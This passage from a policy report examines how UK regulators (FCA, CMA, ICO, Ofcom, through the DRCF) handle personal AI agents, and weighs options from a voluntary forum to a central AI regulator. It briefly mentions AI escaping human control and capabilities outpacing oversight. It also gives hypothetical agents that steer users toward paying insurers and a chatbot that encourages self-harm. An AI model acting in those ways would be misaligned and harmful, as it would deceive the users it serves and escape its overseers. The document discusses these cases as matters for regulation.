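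The FCA expects regulated firms, including the insurer and the user's bank, to work out how they will recognise an agent, what the customer has allowed it to do, and how she can get help if it makes a mistake. They must also decide whether to accept a payment that an agent orders, and consider who would bear the loss if the order was wrong. Their senior managers remain accountable even if another company built the AI.

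The CMA would look at how the technology company treats the user. It could act if the company exaggerated what the agent can do, hid important subscription terms, or failed to disclose that insurers pay for recommendations. Reed Smith's *Regulators turn their attention to agentic AI*, a law firm's summary, reports that the CMA also worries about manipulative designs and about consumers losing the ability to scrutinise purchases they delegate. The CMA can itself decide whether a company has broken consumer law and fine it if so. Its competition powers would apply if insurers' pricing agents began to collude.

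These duties would overlap if, for example, the agent favoured the insurer that paid the technology company the most. The CMA could treat the undisclosed payment as misleading. If the company is authorised, the FCA could ask whether it met the Consumer Duty. The ICO could investigate if the company used her personal data to steer her in a way it had not explained. The law firm Ashurst describes another case, in which a payment agent commits fraud using personal data on a streaming service. That could involve all four regulators, and Ashurst argues that the result would depend on how well they coordinate.

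The DRCF did not name a lead regulator for such cases. The FCA has the strongest reason to act before anyone buys insurance, because the company may need authorisation at launch. After that, the order would probably depend on what went wrong:

| Problem | Likely to act first | Others with a reason to act |
|---|---|---|
| The company provides a regulated financial service without authorisation | FCA | CMA, if the company misled users about its status |
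| The agent favours insurers that secretly pay the company | FCA if the company is authorised, otherwise CMA | ICO, if the company misused personal data |
| The agent sends the user's records to the wrong company | ICO | FCA, if a regulated firm's controls failed |
| The agent directs the user to a fake insurer | FCA | Ofcom, if the agent is a search service; ICO, if the scam exposed personal data |
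| Insurers' pricing agents keep prices artificially high | CMA | FCA, over the treatment of customers |

The forum could help the regulators share what they know and avoid contradictory demands, but it could not decide that one regulator should wait for another.

### The 2026/27 workplan

The DRCF published its next workplan four weeks after the foresight paper. The workplan included research into consumers' attitudes to AI risks, a review of the regulatory measures for managing those risks, and a DRCF Research Lab to coordinate the members' research. The horizon-scanning team planned to study consumer robots, how people will interact with digital services, and how new technologies might change everyday life.

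The review of regulatory measures could be the most useful of these projects for deciding whether existing law is adequate. It resembles a smaller version of the search for regulatory gaps that ministers promised in 2023. In its *Call for Input*, the forum asked for evidence by 2 September 2026. It planned to consider the evidence on consumer attitudes first, then discuss ways of reducing the risks later in the year. Its stated aim was to contribute to the policy debate. If the review reveals a gap, a member will have to fill it with its existing powers, or ministers will have to propose new ones.

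As part of its work on consumers, the forum also hosted a breakfast in Parliament with the all-party group on AI in June 2026 (DRCF, *Maximising Consumer Interests in AI*, 2026). The same month, the DRCF (2026) published lessons from sessions in which members compared their own uses of generative AI. Such exchanges could help members supervise companies. The CMA, for example, has built AI agents that look for drip pricing, in which a seller reveals extra charges only as the customer moves through a purchase.

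### The joint statement and the letter to ministers

On 30 October 2026, the four regulators issued a joint statement, the DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026). They explained how existing laws apply to personal AI agents, what work each already had under way, and how they would keep cooperating as more people used agents.

The regulators had reached much the same legal conclusion in March, but in a paper they did not want read as policy. The October document was a formal statement in all four members' names. It created no new duties, but it made it harder for a company to claim that regulators disagreed about whether the law covered its agent.

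A little over two weeks later, the regulators wrote to the Chancellor, the Secretaries of State responsible for digital policy and for business, and the Minister for AI. They updated the ministers on the forum's work and set out what they expected of firms launching personal agents. The DRCF (2026) published the letter on 16 November.

The regulators also complained about some of those firms. *Latest Agentic Score* (Loosemore, 2026), a blog post on agents and public services, quotes the letter as saying that some firms had engaged constructively, but that "engagement has not been consistently early or open across the relevant regulators". The regulators wanted companies to talk to them "early and openly".

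The phrase "across the relevant regulators" suggests that some firms may have spoken to one regulator and not to others. This would be a particular problem for personal agents, because a company might discuss privacy with the ICO without telling the FCA that its agent will also move money. The forum can ask companies to approach every relevant regulator, and it can tell ministers about those that do not, but it has no power to demand information from companies.

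Loosemore supports the regulators' intervention but criticises the government for not publishing a position of its own. People will also use agents to deal with public services, where a mistake can have serious consequences and redress works differently. Loosemore argues that the government should set rules for this instead of letting technology companies establish the practice first. The forum is poorly placed to fill this gap because, although the ICO oversees public bodies' use of personal data, the four regulators' work on agents mainly concerns people as consumers.

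Individual members have given companies more specific instructions. On 9 March 2026, the CMA published guidance for businesses that use AI agents, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The DRCF's quiet warning to businesses on agentic AI* (2026). The CMA told businesses to be open about their use of agents, and to design and monitor them with consumer law in mind.

The FCA followed the joint letter with its own expectations on 24 November. Its *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) addressed financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. According to Albu, the FCA warned that some products might need authorisation at launch and others later, as they changed. It also expected AI providers to explain the limits of their models' financial information and advice, and to back up those disclaimers with practical safeguards. The FCA plans an "Agentic Policy Sprint" with firms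 and policymakers, but Stan reports that it has not set a date.

The FCA also said it would, if necessary, use its powers against companies that provide regulated services without authorisation. The forum could not have given that warning on its own behalf. If a personal agent broke the rules of all four regulators, each would have to bring its own case under its own law.

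## Whether a forum can replace a central AI regulator

Parliament was asking for closer coordination of digital regulators before the DRCF existed. In 2019, a House of Lords committee found that over a dozen UK regulators had a digital remit but none had complete oversight, according to UK Parliament's *It's time to rein in big tech, says Lords committee*. As the House of Lords Library (2022) records, that committee's report proposed a new Digital Authority. Later proposals differ mainly in how much legal power they would give to whoever does the coordinating. There are four main options:

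- A voluntary forum, which is what the DRCF is now. Regulators choose what to do together, and each keeps its own powers.
- A forum whose members have a legal duty to cooperate. In *Digital regulation* (2021), the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee proposed a strong version of this.
- A coordinating authority, which Parliament would create to align regulators and look for gaps while they go on enforcing their own rules. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, has proposed one in a bill.
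- A central AI regulator, with its own powers to set rules for AI companies and punish those that break them. The Joint Committee on Human Rights (JCHR), which brings together MPs and peers, called for one in September 2026.

Whichever option ministers choose, someone has to keep regulators' interpretations of the same principles compatible, cover risks that fall between their remits, settle conflicts, act against the companies that develop AI models, and answer to Parliament for the results.

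### A legal duty to cooperate

In December 2021, when the DRCF was 17 months old, the Lords committee proposed expanding it into a statutory body with an independent chair, called the "digital regulation board". The committee called the forum "a small step" and found that nobody had overall charge of coordination, according to UK Parliament's *Digital regulation still not joined-up and effective enough* (2021). It also worried that the forum had no robust way to resolve conflicts between regulators as its workload grew, according to the IET's *Peers call for major revamp to digital regulation in fast changing sector*. Ministers refused the proposal in March 2022.

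When the Lords debated the report that July, Lord Clement-Jones still argued for a statutory duty to cooperate (Parallel Parliament's *Digital Regulation*, 2022). Elizabeth Denham, then about to leave her post as information commissioner, wanted stronger powers, including compulsory audits and legal gateways for sharing information, so that technology companies could not go "forum shopping" or play one regulator off against another (quoted in Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*, 2026).

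A duty to cooperate would make that tactic harder, but regulators can consult each other fully and still disagree. Under the Lords committee's plan, the independent chair would have resolved such disagreements, so the chair probably mattered more than the duty. Neither the duty nor the chair would have given any regulator a new power over AI developers.

### The sector-led approach and its limits

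In *Artificial intelligence regulation in the United Kingdom*, published two months after the white paper, Roberts, Babuta and colleagues (2023) saw advantages in relying on existing regulators. They agreed with the white paper that risk depends on context, and added that existing regulators can issue guidance without waiting for a new Act. The EU was already having to revise its draft AI Act to deal with large language models. Regulators working separately may also invent methods that others copy, as the FCA did with its 2015 sandbox.

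But guidance protects people only as well as the law behind it. Regulators also have to hire AI specialists on public salaries, and a government-commissioned report by the Alan Turing Institute found "significant readiness gaps".

Roberts and colleagues were most concerned about general-purpose AI. One model can affect many sectors in different ways, so even a well-funded central team would struggle to coordinate everyone involved. If regulators interpreted the principles differently, companies might look for "the regulatory path of least resistance". They doubted that the sector-led approach would work for such models while ministers were weakening regulatory checks. Even so, they wanted to strengthen existing regulators' powers, skills and coordination.

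A single AI law would face a constitutional obstacle because Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland control some of the relevant policy areas, including health and education. Unless the law rested on powers reserved to Westminster, such as data protection, Westminster would have to either win the devolved administrations' consent or break the convention of seeking it. A central AI regulator would face the same difficulty in supervising AI in Scottish hospitals.

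Some of their fears have not come true. They doubted the CMA would get the powers it needed over large technology firms, but it now has them. The problem of general-purpose models remains. In the King's Speech of July 2024, the new Labour government said it would seek to legislate for requirements on the developers of the most powerful models. More than two years later, no such bill had appeared (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI law*).

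### The regulators' evidence

In July 2025, the Joint Committee on Human Rights began an inquiry into whether existing law protects human rights from AI. On 4 February 2026, it questioned Ofcom and the Information Commissioner's Office, which are both DRCF members, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission, which is outside the forum. The transcript is *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2026).

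Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour member of the committee, compared AI to medicines. She said both are big businesses that can do great good and great damage, and no developed country would go without a medicines regulator. Andrew Breeze of Ofcom replied that the comparison might not fit. He said that if AI is more like electricity, a technology with countless uses, it makes sense to let each sector's regulator deal with its effects. Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs the EHRC, similarly said that AI "is not one thing" and includes both facial recognition and general-purpose chatbots.

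Computer Weekly reported that the regulators favoured a coordinating body over a "super-regulator", but their answers were more guarded. Breeze said Ofcom would want any coordinating body to delegate matters within Ofcom's expertise. He and Stephenson both called the question a live debate, and none of the three witnesses flatly rejected a single regulator. The regulators also had an interest in the answer, since a new regulator might take over some of their work.

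Breeze could not immediately think of an AI harm that none of the three covered, but he mentioned chatbots and image generators that were not clearly covered by online safety law. He later acknowledged a much clearer gap, saying that as far as he knew, no UK body regulates misinformation that is legal but harmful to adults. Parliament deliberately left it out of the Online Safety Act. Better coordination cannot fill that gap, and neither could a new regulator unless Parliament decided to regulate such content.

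Stephenson was more worried about areas with weak oversight, such as social security. The tax authority, HMRC, had used AI to look for people who claimed child benefit after leaving the country. She said that in 63% of the cases, the claimants had not permanently left. Some had returned by a route missing from the data, such as the land border between Ireland and Northern Ireland. None of the DRCF's members specialises in welfare decisions, although the ICO can examine the use of personal data in them.

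Stephenson mainly asked for money. In 2012 the government set the EHRC's budget at £17.1 million, then the minimum it needed to carry out its legal duties. The budget had not changed since, though she expected a small rise in the next financial year. She described this as a 35% cut over ten years, during which the EHRC had also taken on new work. Ministers had promised to discuss regulators' future needs before the 2025 spending review, but she said they had not done so with the EHRC. Even an equal share of the one-off £10 million fund of 2024 would have done little to relieve this continuing shortage.

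The DRCF's members need the EHRC to interpret discrimination law, but they had worked with it on fairness in AI only in a one-off project. When the committee asked about gaps in membership, Breeze said the forum was willing to add members if it found a gap, but that four was "about right" because a larger group would be harder to coordinate. Keeping the group small is reasonable for a forum of digital regulators, but it limits what the forum can do for AI across the economy.

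The EHRC and the ICO both said that they had no power to refuse an AI product before its release. Organisations must consult the ICO about some high-risk uses of personal data, but William Malcolm of the ICO told the committee that it had "no veto as such". He thought the ICO had enough power to act when things went wrong. It was also about to gain powers to demand technical reports and compel witnesses. But he accepted that questions remained about how to regulate foundation models.

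### Lord Holmes's case for an AI Authority

The day before that hearing, Holmes (2026) launched a short paper in the House of Lords that used the number of regulators to support the opposite conclusion. He argued that several regulators, each expert in its own field but not in AI, "look like no competent regulator at all". A company may struggle to find out which rules apply, and a person it harms may not know whom to approach.

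Holmes introduced his Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill in November 2023, as he recalls in *AI 8 Realities, 8 Billion Reasons to Regulate* (Holmes, 2025). It would create an AI Authority to coordinate regulators, identify gaps and monitor system-wide risks. The authority would be an independent statutory body with functions close to the central ones that the white paper gave to government. Holmes cites research by the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, that found 89% of the public supported an independent regulator. This shows demand for independent oversight, but not whether people would prefer an authority that coordinates or one that enforces.

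He also pointed out that ministers were inconsistent in rejecting a general AI law while indicating that they needed legislation on frontier AI, copyright, chatbots and a proposed "AI growth lab" for testing products. At his launch event, Gaia Marcus, the Ada Lovelace Institute's director, warned that "wait-and-see" becomes "whack-a-mole". Ofcom's growing list of duties is some evidence for this.

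Holmes's phrase "no competent regulator at all" goes too far, given Ofcom's AI specialists and the ICO's recent results with developers. An AI Authority would also have to recruit from the same small pool of experts, perhaps leaving existing regulators with fewer. Holmes's argument about gaps is stronger. An authority with an economy-wide remit would be responsible for finding AI risks in housing, policing and welfare, which no DRCF member is.

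### The call for a central AI regulator

Two proposals in September 2026 went further than Holmes's. On 3 September, the campaign group Open Rights Group called for a watchdog, answerable to Parliament, that could block AI deployments and require audits, according to MLex's *UK urged to create independent AI watchdog by privacy campaign group* (2026). On 14 September, the JCHR published its report after ten hearings and over 70 written submissions.

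The Joint Committee on Human Rights found in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that "no single body co-ordinates regulation of AI". The DRCF coordinates four regulators, but the committee was considering the whole economy. It found that the legal framework was patchy and that people could suffer harm and have no redress. In February, Stephenson had given it the example of an Uber Eats driver who could not log on to work because facial recognition software failed to recognise him. The only way he knew to challenge this was to go to court, which he could not have afforded without the EHRC's support.

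In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights shared DSIT's 2024 concern that the law usually holds the organisation using an AI system responsible instead of its developer. It added that powerful developers have too much freedom to pass liability on to their customers. Regulators cannot test systems before release or stop a release they consider too dangerous. The committee explains that the AI Security Institute does test models, but it has no statutory power and developers work with it voluntarily.

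It therefore recommended an AI bill with stricter duties for riskier systems. Developers and users would have to look for risks to human rights and tell people about significant uses of AI. High-risk systems would need approval in advance, and the law would ban some uses. The committee also wanted to prohibit artificial general intelligence and superintelligence that risked widespread, very serious harm, including by escaping human control.

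A single independent regulator would oversee this system. It would be the central point of contact for people with concerns, monitor harms, issue codes of practice, set transparency requirements and punish companies that broke the rules. Rijo adds that it could take systems off the market.

Rijo explains that the committee wanted Parliament to put broad principles in an AI law and leave the detail to codes, which are quicker to update. Low-risk uses, such as planning a social event, would face lighter rules. This deals with much of the concern that the law would soon go out of date, but not with the white paper's other objection, that a new AI regulator would conflict with existing ones. A bank's credit-scoring system would still be subject to financial, equality and data protection law, so the new regulator would have to agree the limits of its role with the FCA, the EHRC and the ICO.

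On 18 November, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), about the most advanced "frontier" models. The committee praised the AI Security Institute's expertise but wrote that it "is not a regulator". Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will see a model before release or learn of an incident. It also does not determine what happens if the institute thinks a model is dangerous and the company disagrees.

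The committee listed ten gaps in the UK's framework, and the absence of a single AI regulator is not one of them. The missing measures include powers to obtain access to models and halt their deployment, independent checks on safety claims, controls on how developers use new models internally, and mandatory incident reporting. The committee also noted that any national regulator would have limited control because companies based in the US and China develop most of the leading models, and open-weight models, which anyone can download, are hard to control after release. A UK regulator could fine a foreign company that does business in the country or block its service, but it could not recall copies of a model that people had already downloaded.

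### Testing the four options

The table compares the options on the five tasks. For the coordinating authority, it assumes only the functions that Holmes describes.

| Task | Voluntary forum | Forum with a duty to cooperate | Coordinating authority | Central AI regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree interpretations | Can, if every member agrees | Members must try, but may still disagree | Can promote a common view across the economy | Can set codes for AI, but others still interpret their own laws |
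| Cover gaps between remits | Can find gaps near its members' fields | The same, unless the law adds members | Can search the whole economy, but others must act | Can act wherever Parliament gives it powers |
| Settle conflicts | Cannot impose an answer | Only if a chair or someone else can decide | Only if it can direct regulators | Can decide within its own remit, but not for other regulators |
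| Act against model developers | Only through members' existing powers | The same | Needs new powers | Can, if the company is within reach of UK law |
| Answer to Parliament | Each regulator answers for itself | A statutory board could answer for joint work | Answers for coordination, but not for others' decisions | Answers for its own rules and enforcement |

The difference shows when users start to treat a companion chatbot as a therapist, a case close to an example Breeze gave the JCHR. Ofcom might be unsure whether the Online Safety Act covers the service. The ICO would want to know how the company uses people's health data. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, which is not in the DRCF, might consider the chatbot a medical device.

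The DRCF could invite the agency to join a project but could not require it to take part. A legal duty would help only if it covered the agency as well as the forum's members. A coordinating authority could notice that nobody was dealing with the chatbot and propose a lead regulator. A central AI regulator could investigate directly, although it would need medical advice and would have to avoid contradicting the agency.

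Now suppose the chatbot encourages self-harm because of a fault in a model that thousands of other companies also use. Coordination would help regulators recognise that the cases were linked, but they would still need a power to make the developer fix the model. The ICO could act if the fault involved personal data, and the CMA might if the developer had misled consumers. Otherwise, regulators would probably have to pursue the companies using the model one at a time.

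The need to regulate developers is therefore the best argument for a new body with legal powers. Parliament could give that body powers over only the developers of the most capable models and leave banks, hospitals and broadcasters to their present regulators, much as DSIT envisaged when it made the case for binding duties in 2024. This would not address the JCHR's concerns about welfare and policing, where the problem is often that a public body uses a simple system badly. A better-funded EHRC might do more about those concerns than a regulator of frontier models.

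A central AI regulator could strengthen or weaken accountability to Parliament. Each of the DRCF's four members can explain its own decisions to a parliamentary committee, but none has to answer for a problem that all four consider someone else's responsibility. Parliament could more easily question a central regulator about such a problem. But accountability could get worse if the new regulator and an existing one blamed each other. Ministers gave a similar reason in 2022 for refusing to put the DRCF on a statutory footing.

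### The government's reply

Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, kept these choices open after the JCHR reported. Narayan (2026) wrote to Liam Byrne, chair of the business committee, that the government was examining how existing institutions and rules should respond, and was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

The government's reply to the JCHR was due by 14 November. On 17 November, campaigners wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, to complain that it had not arrived and to ask for an AI bill and an independent oversight body (*Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation*, Open Rights Group, 2026). The government published its reply on 20 November and emphasised the continuing role of existing specialist regulators, according to *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026). The reply addresses who should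 regulate particular uses of AI, but it leaves largely unresolved who should regulate developers, since no specialist regulator has general responsibility for their models.

Burnham discussed developers ten days later before the Liaison Committee, which is made up of select committee chairs. The AI Security Institute had just warned him that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. He proposed four principles: human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and the use of AI for good. Byrne (2026) published a transcript of their exchange in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

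Burnham wants G20 countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety at their summit in November 2027, during the UK's presidency. Asked about a domestic AI bill, he indicated that international principles should come first, Business Quarter reports. He accepted that governments might need to introduce safeguards before then, and acknowledged that the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, now before Parliament, does not fully address the wider problems of AI.

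Most leading developers are abroad and would prefer one set of rules to many, which is a good reason to seek international agreement but a weaker reason to delay a domestic bill. Some country has to enforce whatever the G20 agrees, and the UK has no body with the legal power to require incident reports or independent checks from frontier developers. For now, Burnham is asking companies to be open and offering them the institute's help with evaluations. Byrne told him that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe, which is the kind of dispute a voluntary system leaves the company to settle.

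Burnham also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. The Budget had added £500 million for frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, according to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The Cabinet committee could help departments work together and decide whether to legislate, but it will not be a regulator. The government has set no timetable for an AI bill.
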